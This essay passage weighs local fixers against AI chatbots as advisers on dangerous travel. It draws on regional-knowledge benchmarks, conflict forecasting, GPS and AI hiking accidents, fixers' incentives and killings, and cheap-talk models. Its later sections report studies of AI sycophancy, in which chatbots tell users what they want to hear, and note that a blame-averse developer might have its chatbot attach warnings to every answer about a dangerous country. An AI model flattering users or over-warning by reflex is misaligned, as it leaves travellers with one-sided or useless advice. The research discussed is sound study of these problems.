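The test covers a narrow kind of knowledge, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions came from a single survey report, and a wrong fertility rate wouldn't endanger a traveller. But much of what a traveller needs to know about danger, such as which bridge floods or which checkpoint changes hands at night, is also scarce in published prose.

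*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that kind of knowledge. It collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and licensing exams. It separates regional facts recorded in major English reference works from those found mainly in local sources, such as details of local historical figures and folk practices. Four leading models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the locally recorded facts. The size of this gap is approximate because a language model sorted the facts, and human annotators agreed with it on 76% of a sample.

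Taken together, 23 models did no better than guessing on 13.6% of the regional questions, whether asked in English or in the original language. Among the countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions.

All four leading models also scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. Faulty machine translation into English may explain part of this gap. If it doesn't explain all of it, a correspondent who asks in English may get a worse answer than a resident who asks the same model the same question in the local language. The results for Yorùbá and Igbo in *NaijaFacts* show the opposite pattern, probably because little text in those languages is online.

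Coverage is also uneven within rich countries. The models tested in *CARTE* (2026) did better on France's capital region than on the rest of the country, as a fixer from the capital might. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on nearly 15,000 questions about American counties, drawn from local news, census figures and local Reddit forums. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. The 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, but English-language text covers the United States better than any other country.

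### Dangers that change after training

A model's training data end on some date, and without a search tool it has no information about anything later. On a road where armed men move a checkpoint overnight, even last week's information may be too old.

When a model lacks recent news, it may fall back on a country's reputation. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, only the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked them to predict whether deaths in armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Nemkova also counted English-language news articles per violent event in 22 countries since 2020, and found about 64 for Israel and 0.29 for Myanmar.

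In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama 3.3 predicted an escalation in all 210 test periods, and escalations followed in 53 of them (25%). Because the model always predicted an escalation, the risk after a warning was the same as the base rate, which made the warnings useless. In the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted an escalation in 120 periods, and it missed all five that happened, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Like an embassy that tells its citizens to stay away for the whole of a war, each model gave the same forecast throughout, so its forecasts could not distinguish more dangerous months from less dangerous ones.

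A simple statistical model that used figures on recent violence, without the country's name, did better overall than both. It had a month of recent data that the language models lacked, so its better result does not prove, as Nemkova claims, that they failed to use information they had. When Nemkova gave the language models a three-month trend in the number of violent events, their predictions got worse for most countries. This is stronger evidence against them, although they still lacked the death counts that the statistical model used.

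Many chatbots can now search the web, which should help when their information is outdated or missing, as long as someone has written about the road. Pendry's interviewees got their news from phone calls and a WhatsApp group of local journalists, sources that search engines can't reach. Planted information can also fill search results more easily when little has been published about a place.

Tests of whether web search makes AI models more accurate have had mixed results. Search improved the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% on Gao and colleagues' questions about American counties, but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. Many of the answers were in county newsletters and forum threads that search engines index poorly.

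Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, gave GPT-4 summaries of recent news and weekly death counts, then asked it to forecast the next month's deaths. With this material, its average error fell from 176 deaths to 97 for Iran but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. They suggest that the material retrieved for Somalia may have been sparse or noisy. Their tables also give identical results for Ethiopia with and without the news, which looks like a copying error, so these figures are weak evidence. Search tools have improved since, but they still can't retrieve information about events that nobody reported.

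An AI adviser can also give answers that are more precise than its information justifies. *DangerMaps* (Oppenlaender, 2025) describes a prototype that divides a city map into squares 75 metres wide and uses a language model to score the safety of each from 0 to 100. The scores depend on the traveller, and the example map is for a 35-year-old man walking alone in Helsinki. A green square would look the same to him whether the model had found detailed reports about that street or had relied on Helsinki's general reputation for safety.

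### Whether people notice the gaps

Gaps in an adviser's knowledge do less harm if the client can recognise them. People usually judge what an adviser knows by generalising from what they have seen the adviser do well, and with language models they often generalise wrongly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing it answer a question. Where mistakes would do serious harm, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people had become confident in the models on questions they answered wrongly.

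A traveller bound for Chad might test a chatbot by asking about the capital and the president. Claude Opus 5 would almost certainly answer correctly, since it got 98% of the political questions right across Africa, but its overall score for Chad was 28.8%, the lowest of the 54 countries. The correct answers would make her more confident in the model without giving her any evidence of what it had learned about the roads.

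Correspondents can make the same mistake with people. Fluent English is the first ability a visitor notices in a fixer, but in Pendry's account the fixers who spoke it were in Kabul, and the journalists with the best local contacts often spoke almost no English.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that participants in an experiment relied on a machine-learning model more for cases unlike its training data than for cases similar to it. A plausible reason is that people also feel less sure of themselves on strange cases, so they rely on the model when it is weakest. Telling participants that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance. A traveller can apply that warning by assuming that a chatbot is worse on a remote district than on the capital.

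In a later study, *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, in some rounds with a label from GPT-4 and in others without help. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right 80% of the time. When its label was wrong, lay people followed it 75.5% of the time and tutors 66.0%, which suggests that experience protects people from bad advice.

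The protection is smaller than it looks, because many participants would have made the same mistakes without the AI. The table gives the share of answers that matched the AI's, including in the rounds where participants could not see its label:

| | Lay participants | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, label hidden | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| AI wrong, label shown | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| AI right, label hidden | 77.7% | 74.9% |
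| AI right, label shown | 86.6% | 79.4% |

Tutors followed the AI less often than lay participants did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When participants could see the AI's label, lay participants' answers matched it 11 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap for tutors was 13 points, so the two groups were about equally poor at telling good labels from bad. When the label was hidden, both gaps were more than 20 points. Seeing the label made people more likely to give the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

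The lay participants still did slightly better overall with the labels (74.2% correct, against 70.3% for the tutors), because the AI was usually right. Someone who followed it every time would have scored 80%. Chen and colleagues also made sure the AI was right on the first five items, so participants began with a good impression of it, as a traveller might after a few easy questions.

Without AI, the tutors did no better at the task than the lay participants, so they are a poor stand-in for residents, who know more than visitors about their own roads. The experiment shows that experienced people resist advice more, but not whether local knowledge would help them resist correct advice or incorrect advice.

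### Travellers sent the wrong way

People had accidents from trusting devices in unfamiliar places before chatbots existed. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl, Schöning and Hecht, 2017) analysed 158 detailed news reports of deaths and accidents linked to satellite navigation. A recurring cause was missing information about the road, such as its surface or the clearance under a bridge. The device sent drivers down a road because it was on the map, without data on whether they could use it. A chatbot can make the same error if it has a route's name but little information about its condition.

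Gemini gave bad advice to the three hikers rescued from Mount Shasta, but they also made mistakes of their own. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they had planned an eight-hour ascent, which would have put them on the summit about an hour before the recommended turnaround time. The ascent took 16 hours, and by noon they could have known they were late without asking a chatbot. "I think they kind of turned their brains off," said Nick Meyers, whose Forest Service team responded to the call, in Peterson (2026), *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*.

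Meyers's team also met a man whose AI-generated map had landmarks on the wrong side of a mountain near the trailhead. In British Columbia, a helicopter had to lift a 16-year-old off a ledge on Crown Mountain after he planned his hike with the chatbot Claude. News stories focused on Claude, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, so it is hard to tell which source misled him, or whether any did.

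In another case, a local guide caught the mistake. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a list from a betting company, retells a BBC story about two tourists in Peru who were about to set out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", at around 4,000 metres, when a guide told them that no such place existed. The list is a poor source for the details, but the story shows an easy check. A resident will usually know whether a trail exists, even though he may not know whether it is safe today.

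So far, rescues have not obviously increased as AI use has grown. The share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to the park's superintendent. Yet Meyers's office, which averages a dozen rescues a year, was on course for a typical number in 2026. Search-and-rescue teams in Wyoming had received 312 calls by late October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. Weather and visitor numbers also affect these figures, and a few extra accidents would not stand out in them. But if chatbots were much worse than the guidebooks, apps and social media posts they replaced, rescues might have risen noticeably by now.

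### When a model may still know more than the visitor

These gaps are all relative to what a well-informed resident knows, or to what the same model gets right about richer countries. Someone who has just arrived has larger gaps. Claude Opus 5 answered 28% of the *NaijaFacts* questions correctly in English. Few first-time visitors to Nigeria could do as well, and fewer still would match its score on African politics.

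Models can also reason about events that are not in their training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested leading models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after their training data ended. The models often reasoned well about strategy, considering each side's incentives and material limits as well as its rhetoric. This is useful for someone deciding whether to fly to the region, but it helps little with local decisions such as which bridge to cross.

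A current model may well give a newcomer a more accurate base rate for danger than her own guess. She can learn from it that one country is far more dangerous than another, or that kidnapping is a greater risk than shelling. She can then ask the fixer whether a particular road is safe.

There is also a mathematical reason why ignorance strengthens the case for using a model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who has her own estimate and a model's estimate but does not know how good the model is. They ask when she can give the model's estimate some fixed weight and be sure that, on average, she will do no worse than she would alone, and will do better in at least some of the cases she considers possible. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the model's estimate is at least somewhat related to the truth, she can do this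 when her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If they tend to go in the same direction, she can do it only when:

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of her estimate once the truth is fixed}}{\text{total variance of her estimate}}$$

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the model's estimate and the truth. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. It is close to 1 for a visitor who is nearly guessing and close to 0 for a resident who is nearly always right. The visitor can therefore gain from a mediocre model, while the resident can be sure of gaining only if the model's errors barely covary with her own.

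In the forecasting and social-science data that Byun and Wilder examined, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Foreign correspondents probably err in the same direction as the models too, since they have read much of the same English-language coverage that the models trained on. A fixer's cousin in the district has probably read none of it, so his mistakes are more likely to be different.

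To show that a model judges the danger on a particular road better than a visitor does, researchers would have to ask both before the outcome was known. The questions should compare two roads in the same district, or one road in different weeks, because a model could do well at comparing countries from their reputations alone. Researchers could count attacks, closures and new checkpoints on those roads, since disasters are too rare to be a practical measure. Residents should answer the same questions, because if the model does better than the visitor but much worse than residents, the visitor has a reason to find a fixer before setting out.

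## What the adviser stands to gain or lose

A fixer may know a road perfectly and still tell his client something he doesn't believe. She can't check his beliefs, but she can check whether he is coming with her, which suggests an argument for trusting him:

1. He will be in the same car.
2. Whatever happens to her on the road will happen to him too.
3. He wants to avoid it as much as she does.
4. So he will call the road safe enough only if he believes it is safe enough for her.

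The argument rules out the most blatant lies, since a fixer who knows that gunmen are waiting at a bridge won't drive there for a day's pay. The argument is weaker when the chance of harm is a few per cent and the pay is certain.

Sometimes the fixer doesn't travel with the client. One Kabul fixer in Pendry's study was willing to stay behind while a local journalist went with the client, and a relative who vouches for a road by phone takes no risk on it. The client may also stay behind. In *Media, Molvi and Malala*, Ashraf (2020) describes driving into Pakistan's Swat valley to film for the New York Times in 2009, when the Taliban were closing girls' schools there. The Times reporter waited in a guesthouse in Islamabad, 250 kilometres away.

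### Ajmal Naqshbandi in Helmand

In January 2007 Daniele Mastrogiacomo of the Italian newspaper La Repubblica phoned Ajmal Naqshbandi, a young Afghan journalist who had interpreted for him before. Mastrogiacomo wanted to record the Taliban, according to The Millions' *Staff Pick* (2011). Naqshbandi arranged an interview with a Taliban commander in the southern province of Helmand. His friends advised him not to go. The International Reporting Project's *The Italian Lived; the Afghan Died* reports that he told them the money was good and Taliban commanders had promised safe passage. Naqshbandi had recently married, and his family had no other earner.

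The meeting was a trap. On March 4 the Taliban seized both journalists and their driver, Sayed Agha, whom they beheaded within days. On March 19 they released Mastrogiacomo in exchange for five Taliban prisoners. They kept Naqshbandi, demanded more prisoners, and beheaded him on April 8 after the Afghan government refused, according to Refworld's *Journalists Killed in 2007* (2008). The government said that the first exchange should have freed him too. The Nation's *The Story of a Fixer* notes that what happened in the negotiations remains in dispute.

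The three men shared the danger until the bargaining began. Italy then had 1,800 troops in Afghanistan and a prime minister who phoned the Afghan president several times on Mastrogiacomo's behalf. Naqshbandi had no such government behind him. Other fixers understood the difference, and in *Fixer* Razumovskaya quotes one of them, a friend of Naqshbandi's, as saying "if I'm kidnapped, I'm gone."

A fixer's greater risk gives him a strong motive to judge danger carefully, but it doesn't tell him whether a promise of safety will be kept. If kidnappers would probably ransom the client and kill him, he has more reason than she does to avoid them, so his willingness to go might seem a stronger reason to trust him. Naqshbandi seems to have believed what he said about safe passage, but the Taliban didn't keep their promise. He had some reason for confidence, since he had earlier taken the American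 reporter Christian Parenti to a tense interview with Taliban fighters, and everyone had come back safely.

### Dangers that only one of them faces

A fixer's risk often continues after the client has flown home. In December 2003 Pakistani police arrested two French reporters for travelling near the Afghan border without permission, along with their fixer, Khawar Mehdi Rizvi. As a Pakistani citizen, Rizvi was the only one of the three who hadn't broken the visa rules. The reporters got bail after two weeks and went home. *The Fixers* (Witchel, 2004) reports that the authorities held Rizvi for more than three months, and that he says they tortured him.

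For *Reporting in Conflict Zones in Pakistan*, Baloch and Andresen (2020) interviewed fixers and foreign correspondents in 2019 about work in two of the country's most dangerous provinces. After one fixer in Quetta worked with a foreign journalist for the first time, intelligence agents followed him. He visited them every day to show that he wasn't serving a foreign agenda, and it took him two years to convince them. Baloch and Andresen found that fixers rarely have insurance, and fixers said that foreign colleagues rarely help when they get into trouble. Several correspondents disagreed. A former Guardian journalist said that when fixers of his were kidnapped in Afghanistan, senior executives, including the editor, worked to free them.

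When a fixer judges whether a trip is safe, he may be thinking of the danger to himself rather than to his client. Because he fears a visit from the police next month, he may refuse a trip that would be safe for her. He may also feel safe on a road where his accent and relatives protect him but a foreigner would attract kidnappers. She should ask separately about the danger to each of them.

### Pay and the freedom to refuse

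Even when the correspondent and the fixer face the same danger, they may accept different levels of risk. The correspondent in the earlier example won't go if the risk is above about 2%. A fixer whose family depends on the fee might accept 5%. If the risk on a road is 4%, he can honestly call it safe enough and get into the car, though it is twice her limit. His presence shows that the trip is worth the risk to him.

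A fixer's fee can be large by local standards. Witchel reports that one American correspondent saw the daily rate in Afghanistan rise from $30 to $300 in the autumn of 2001. In *Journalism “fixers”, hyper-precarity and the violence of the entrepreneurial self*, Ashraf and Phelan (2022) describe Aftab Ahmad, a cameraman in Peshawar whose Pakistani employer paid him about $300 a month. Foreign outlets paid him $200 to $300 for each risky video, which came to about $2,000 a month, or nearly nine tenths of his income.

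Ahmad knew the danger well, and often thought that his family might be able to identify his body only by his glasses. He kept taking dangerous work for years, and stopped once he had a studio that made wedding videos. This is one case, and he had other reasons to stop, but it suggests that a fixer with another source of income may accept less risk.

Money can also affect what a fixer believes. Ashraf, who worked as a fixer himself, recalls that when he covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda, he struggled not to think about the threat and turned his mind to what the story could do for his career. A fixer who has learned to do this may sincerely understate the danger to his client, because he has overlooked threats that he knows the place well enough to notice.

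Some fixers do turn down work. A London-based correspondent told Baloch and Andresen that she had struggled to find anyone in Peshawar willing to work on a story about the doctor who helped locate Osama bin Laden. After Naqshbandi's death, the most experienced Afghan fixers no longer wanted to arrange meetings with the Taliban, according to Frontline Club's *The death of Ajmal Naqshbandi*.

But if a fixer refuses a job, it may just go to someone less careful. Pakistani fixers told Witchel that they often tried to talk correspondents out of dangerous trips but feared losing the work if they refused. "For the money offered, there is always someone who will take them," one said. Kathy Gannon, a longtime Associated Press correspondent in the region, said that people there wanted to help and were uncomfortable saying no.

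When a client keeps asking fixers until one agrees, his yes is weaker evidence that the trip is safe. If she asks up to five fixers, each right about 80% of safe trips and 80% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will approve a dangerous trip 67% of the time. If 20% of all trips end badly, the risk after that yes is about 14%, compared with 5.9% if she asks only one fixer and he says yes.

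Higher pay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dogbevi, the Ghanaian fixer, told GIJN that $100 a day wouldn't cover the danger to him, because he faces the consequences after the visitors leave. He now adds possible hazards to his fee, including money for a lawyer. The extra money is fair to him, but if he earns it only by going, it gives him a stronger reason to go. A client who wants candid advice can promise to pay for the day whether or not they make the trip.

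Such a promise removes only the financial motive. Ashraf earned $100 a day from the New York Times, but he writes that he cared most about drawing attention to girls' education in Swat. Like a correspondent, a fixer may take risks because he believes in the story.

These accounts come from people with grievances, and sometimes with a theory to defend. Baloch and Andresen found the fixers they interviewed through personal contacts, and Ashraf analyses his own experience using Marx's ideas. The accounts are good evidence that fixers feel pressure to go, but they don't show how often that pressure leads fixers to give false reassurance.

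### When the fixer sees the danger and the client insists

Sometimes the fixer gives an honest warning and the client ignores it, as happened to Dogbevi's colleague at the forest. A fixer in the port city of Gwadar told Baloch and Andresen that he always urged visiting journalists to report in a balanced way, "but they do what they like", and local people suffered as a result.

A fixer who needs the work may object once and then get into the car. His presence is little evidence of what he thinks of the road, but a correspondent who wasn't paying attention, or a colleague who joined the trip later, may take it as reassurance. This mistake is easy to make if he objected politely. Before leaving, the correspondent could ask him whether he would make this trip today if nobody were paying him.

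Fixers also overrule people. When Ashraf came to Ziauddin Yousafzai's home in Swat to film his daughter Malala, then a schoolgirl, Yousafzai was reluctant to let him in. Ashraf phoned the Times reporter in Islamabad, and they agreed to keep pressing. Ashraf begged at the door until Yousafzai opened it. In her memoir, Malala writes that her uncle said "over and over" that cameras in the house were too risky, but she adds that Pashtuns find it hard to refuse hospitality.

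The Taliban shot her in 2012, but she survived. Many outlets, including the BBC, had made her well known by then, so nobody can say how much the documentary added to her danger. Ashraf writes that it did not occur to him at the time that he was putting the family at risk. He knew the valley and had interviewed the local Taliban leader several times, but the family knew their own situation better, and he needed to finish the film.

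### How much a biased adviser can convey

A correspondent who suspects that her fixer wants her to go too far can try to allow for this when she weighs his advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much she can still learn from him if he knows she is doing so. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out that the problem also arises with lobbyists, management consultants and financial advisers.

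The standard case can be pictured as a 100-kilometre road from the hotel towards the fighting. The fixer knows the best place for the correspondent to stop, while she knows only that every point is equally likely. He can tell her anything without penalty, and she then decides how far to drive. He would like her to go somewhat further than is best for her, perhaps because a longer trip pays more. This gap, *b*, is expressed as a share of the road's length, so at *b* = 0.05 he always wants her to go 5 kilometres too far. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between where she stops and that person's ideal stopping point.

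If she took his figures literally, he would add 5 kilometres to each. If she then subtracted 5, he would add 10, and so on, so she can't rely on an exact figure. She can rely on vaguer messages. At *b* = 0.05, he can credibly send three:

| What he tells her | Best stopping point | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close | 0 to 13 km | 7 km |
| Go part of the way | 13 to 47 km | 30 km |
| Go far | 47 to 100 km | 73 km |

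He has no reason to lie when the choice is this coarse. Suppose the best stopping point is 10 kilometres, so he would like her to drive 15. If he tells the truth, she will drive 7 kilometres, 8 short of what he wants. If he exaggerates, she will drive 30, which is 15 too many for him.

The largest number of messages that she can tell apart is the smallest whole number not below:

$$-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}$$

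This gives 3 messages for *b* = 0.05, 2 for *b* = 0.1 and 1 for *b* = 0.25. With only one message, she hears the same thing whatever he knows, so she learns nothing. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) calculates her average squared error in each case, which on this road corresponds to typical errors of about 13, 18 and 29 kilometres.

In the three-message case, "stay close" places the answer within a 13-kilometre stretch of road, while "go far" places it only within a 53-kilometre stretch. A fixer who wants to go further can be more precise when he tells her to hold back, which is another reason to believe a warning more readily than a reassurance.

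The model also shows that deferring completely to a biased adviser can be better than second-guessing him. When *b* is 0.05, letting him choose where to stop would take her 5 kilometres too far every time, while her error from interpreting his messages is 13 kilometres. Even when *b* is 0.25, his choice would be 25 kilometres off and hers about 29. However, the model treats stopping too late as no worse than stopping too early by the same distance, and all his errors would be in the dangerous direction. Near a front line, she should prefer the larger error if it more often means stopping too early.

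Real advisers are often more honest than the model predicts. In experiments on this kind of communication, people persistently share more information than the theory predicts (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022, *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*). But the model also assumes that the client knows exactly how biased her adviser is, and a newcomer rarely does.

A client who doesn't know how readily an adviser warns can badly misjudge the risk of a trip. A reassuring adviser might warn on only half of dangerous trips and 5% of safe ones. He is about as good at telling the two apart as the 80% adviser, but slower to warn. If 20% of trips end badly, he reassures on 860 of every 1,000 trips, and 100 of those end badly, so the risk after his reassurance is about 11.6%. A client who mistook him for the 80% adviser would put it at 5.9%. His warnings deserve more attention than the 80% adviser's, because 71%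 of them are right, compared with 50%.

### An adviser that is never in the car

A chatbot can't be kidnapped or arrested, so shared danger is no reason to trust it. It also doesn't need a day's fee, so it loses nothing by telling a traveller to stay at the hotel. Its advice may still be biased, because developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

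A fixer who earns by the trip tends to advise going, whoever the client is, while a sycophantic chatbot tends to favour whatever the user already wants. On the same afternoon, an eager traveller may get reassurance about a road and a nervous one may get a warning about it. A traveller who wants to go can check for this by asking again in a new conversation, writing as if she would rather not go.

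The broadest experiment on whether sycophancy changes decisions had a surprisingly encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, while others first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

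The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet on average it moved people away from their first leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

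The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points and narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push people's choices measurably further apart than they were without any chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery.

If they are right, the result may not hold for travel on remote roads. None of their tasks involved physical danger, and the chatbot could help with most of them from general knowledge. For a district that few people write about, a chatbot may have little information to outweigh its sycophancy. If a traveller says she has already booked the driver, it may then mostly tell her what she hopes to hear.

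Accurate information can mislead her too if it is one-sided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that someone who receives only examples chosen to fit her guess will grow more certain of it, even if she reasons perfectly and has little evidence that the guess is right. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Among those who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. A traveller who asks for accounts of people who drove a road safely may likewise get true stories and become more confident without learning how often the drive goes wrong.

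The results for personal disputes are more worrying. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it than people who used a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person's point of view less often, yet participants trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

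The same pattern would be dangerous for travellers, because the adviser they trusted most would be the one that left out the reasons to stay. They might not realise it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users seldom notice sycophancy, and that models tuned to sound warm become less reliable and more sycophantic.

Whether competition between developers will make this worse depends partly on what users want, and the evidence on that conflicts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people chose sycophantic AI over more balanced alternatives when discussing personal dilemmas. They chose it because the conversation was easy and it seemed to understand them, rather than for the quality of its advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic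 chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings may be true, since the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and people may want only a certain amount of agreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

Developers could also face a lawsuit and bad publicity if a traveller died after their chatbot called a road safe. News reports of the Mount Shasta rescue named Gemini. But a wrong warning that keeps someone at home makes no news, so a developer that worried only about blame would have its chatbot attach a warning to every answer about a dangerous country.

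The number of people being advised also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. A fault that endangered one in a million of them would affect 900 people, so a developer has good reason to look for faults that recur across many conversations. It has much less reason to check what its chatbot says about one road in Helmand, whereas a fixer's own life may depend on being right about that road.

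## Advisers that are deceived or controlled by others

A fixer who knows a road well and wants the correspondent to get home alive can still drive her into an ambush because someone has lied to him. He can also do it on purpose because he works for the attackers. The argument for deferring to him therefore depends on its third premise, that nobody who wishes the correspondent harm has deceived her fixer or taken control of him.

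A mistaken adviser has misread the evidence or never had it. A deceived adviser may reason well, but from false information that someone made up to mislead him. A controlled adviser serves someone else, so his advice depends on what that person wants the correspondent to do. All three may tell her the same thing, such as "the road is fine".

A fixer's local knowledge protects a correspondent from mistakes, but much less from deception. The fixer Ajmal Naqshbandi had dealt with the Taliban before, yet he seems to have believed their promise of safe passage. Kidnappers also appear to have deceived the fixer who helped Daniel Pearl, the American reporter abducted in Karachi in 2002. If an adviser may have been deceived, the correspondent can ask where he got his information and check it through someone else. If someone else controls the adviser, his local knowledge makes him more dangerous,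 because he knows which roads are unwatched.

Even a small chance of control matters a great deal. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser serves people who mean to kidnap her, and suppose that in that case he always reassures her and the trip always ends badly. With *b*, *w* and *r* as before (the base rate, the share of dangerous trips on which an honest adviser warns and the share of safe trips on which he reassures):

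$$\text{risk after a reassurance} = \frac{q + (1-q)\,b(1-w)}{q + (1-q)\,[\,b(1-w) + (1-b)r\,]}$$

Where 2% of trips end badly, a reassurance from the 80% adviser leaves a risk of about 0.5%. A 1% chance that he is controlled raises the risk to about 1.8%, and a 2% chance raises it to about 3%, above the correspondent's limit of about 2%. More skill would hardly help, because even if honest advisers were never wrong, a 2% chance of control would leave a risk of about 2%.

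The chance that someone else is deceiving or controlling the adviser is close to zero for a hiker, since nobody gains by sending her up the wrong valley. It is much higher for a reporter who is investigating armed men or trying to meet them.

Someone who controls an adviser can also use a warning to set a trap. A correspondent who obeys a warning usually loses only a story. But if a stranger tells her to leave her hotel at once in a car he has sent, getting in means trusting him with her life. She can still heed the warning by leaving some other way.

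### The fixer called Martin

In the summer of 2018, three Russians set out to film the Wagner Group in the Central African Republic. Wagner was a Russian mercenary company that press reports had linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin. Orkhan Dzhemal was a well-known war reporter, Alexander Rastorguyev a documentary filmmaker and Kirill Radchenko a cameraman. TsUR, an investigative outlet financed by the exiled former oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky, paid for the trip.

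While looking for a fixer, the team contacted Kirill Romanovsky, a correspondent for the Federal News Agency, which they knew was tied to Prigozhin. According to The Daily Beast's *Russian Journalists Murdered in Africa May Have Been Set Up*, they told Romanovsky in June that they wanted to make a film about his boss. He said he liked the idea and recommended a man called Martin, whom he claimed to have known for more than a decade and who had supposedly worked with the United Nations.

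The three men never heard Martin's voice. According to Meduza's *‘Planned and professional’*, Romanovsky asked them not to phone Martin, saying Martin's connection was too weak, and gave different surnames for him at different times. Martin promised by text to arrange a driver and a place to stay.

They landed in Bangui, the capital, on July 28. Nobody met them, and the house Martin was supposed to have rented was unavailable. He told them he was busy and would see them in Bambari, a town about 380 kilometres away. They took a taxi to a hotel and began working with a local driver, Bienvenu Duvokamoy. On July 30 they drove to the town of Sibut and left that evening on the road north. About 23 kilometres further on, gunmen shot all three dead, but the driver survived.

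Bambari lies to the east, and accounts differ on why the men went north. The Daily Beast reports that they had decided to visit a nearer town instead. But *The Murder of Three Russian Journalists Should Not Go Unsolved* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) reports that, according to people who worked with them, the men said at their last check-in that they were heading towards Bambari. *Three Russian journalists murdered in Central African Republic* (Coynash, 2019) says they seem to have believed the driver was taking them to Martin.

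The Dossier Center, an investigative group that Khodorkovsky also founded and funded, concluded that Martin had probably never existed. Romanovsky had described him as a Dutch UN official, but the investigators found nobody matching that description in Dutch registration records. Martin's phone was in the name of "Erika Mustermann", a German placeholder like Jane Doe. Throughout July he told the journalists that he was in Bambari, but phone records placed him in Bangui, according to Meduza's *Investigators find evidence tying last July's murder of three Russian journalists* (2019). The same records show at least 47 calls in three days between the driver and a gendarme who stayed close to the journalists. In July and August the gendarme made 98 calls to a Russian whom the Dossier Center links to Prigozhin.

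The official account is that the journalists were killed in a robbery. The Investigative Committee of Russia's *СК России продолжает устанавливать обстоятельства убийства российских журналистов в ЦАР* (January 2019) describes Arabic-speaking gunmen who stopped the car, demanded the men's belongings and cameras, and shot them when they resisted. Soldiers at the Sibut checkpoint had warned the journalists not to drive at night. The committee agrees that Romanovsky supplied Martin's number, but says the journalists missed Martin because they arrived two days early. It also says they found the driver themselves in a café, whereas the Dossier Center says Martin sent them the driver's details. A year later, the committee still said the motive was robbery and rejected the theory of a planned killing, according to Caucasian Knot's *ICRF insists on robbery version in case on journalists' murder in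 CAR* (2020).

Neither side is neutral. Khodorkovsky paid for both the trip and the investigation into it, and his outlet would look less careless if the deaths came from a murder plot than from a robbery on a badly planned trip. The committee accused TsUR of trying to excuse its own mistakes. However, The Moscow Times reports that Khodorkovsky had already stopped funding TsUR and said it was partly to blame, which doesn't look like an attempt to protect it. The committee belongs to a state whose dealings with Prigozhin were a subject of the film.

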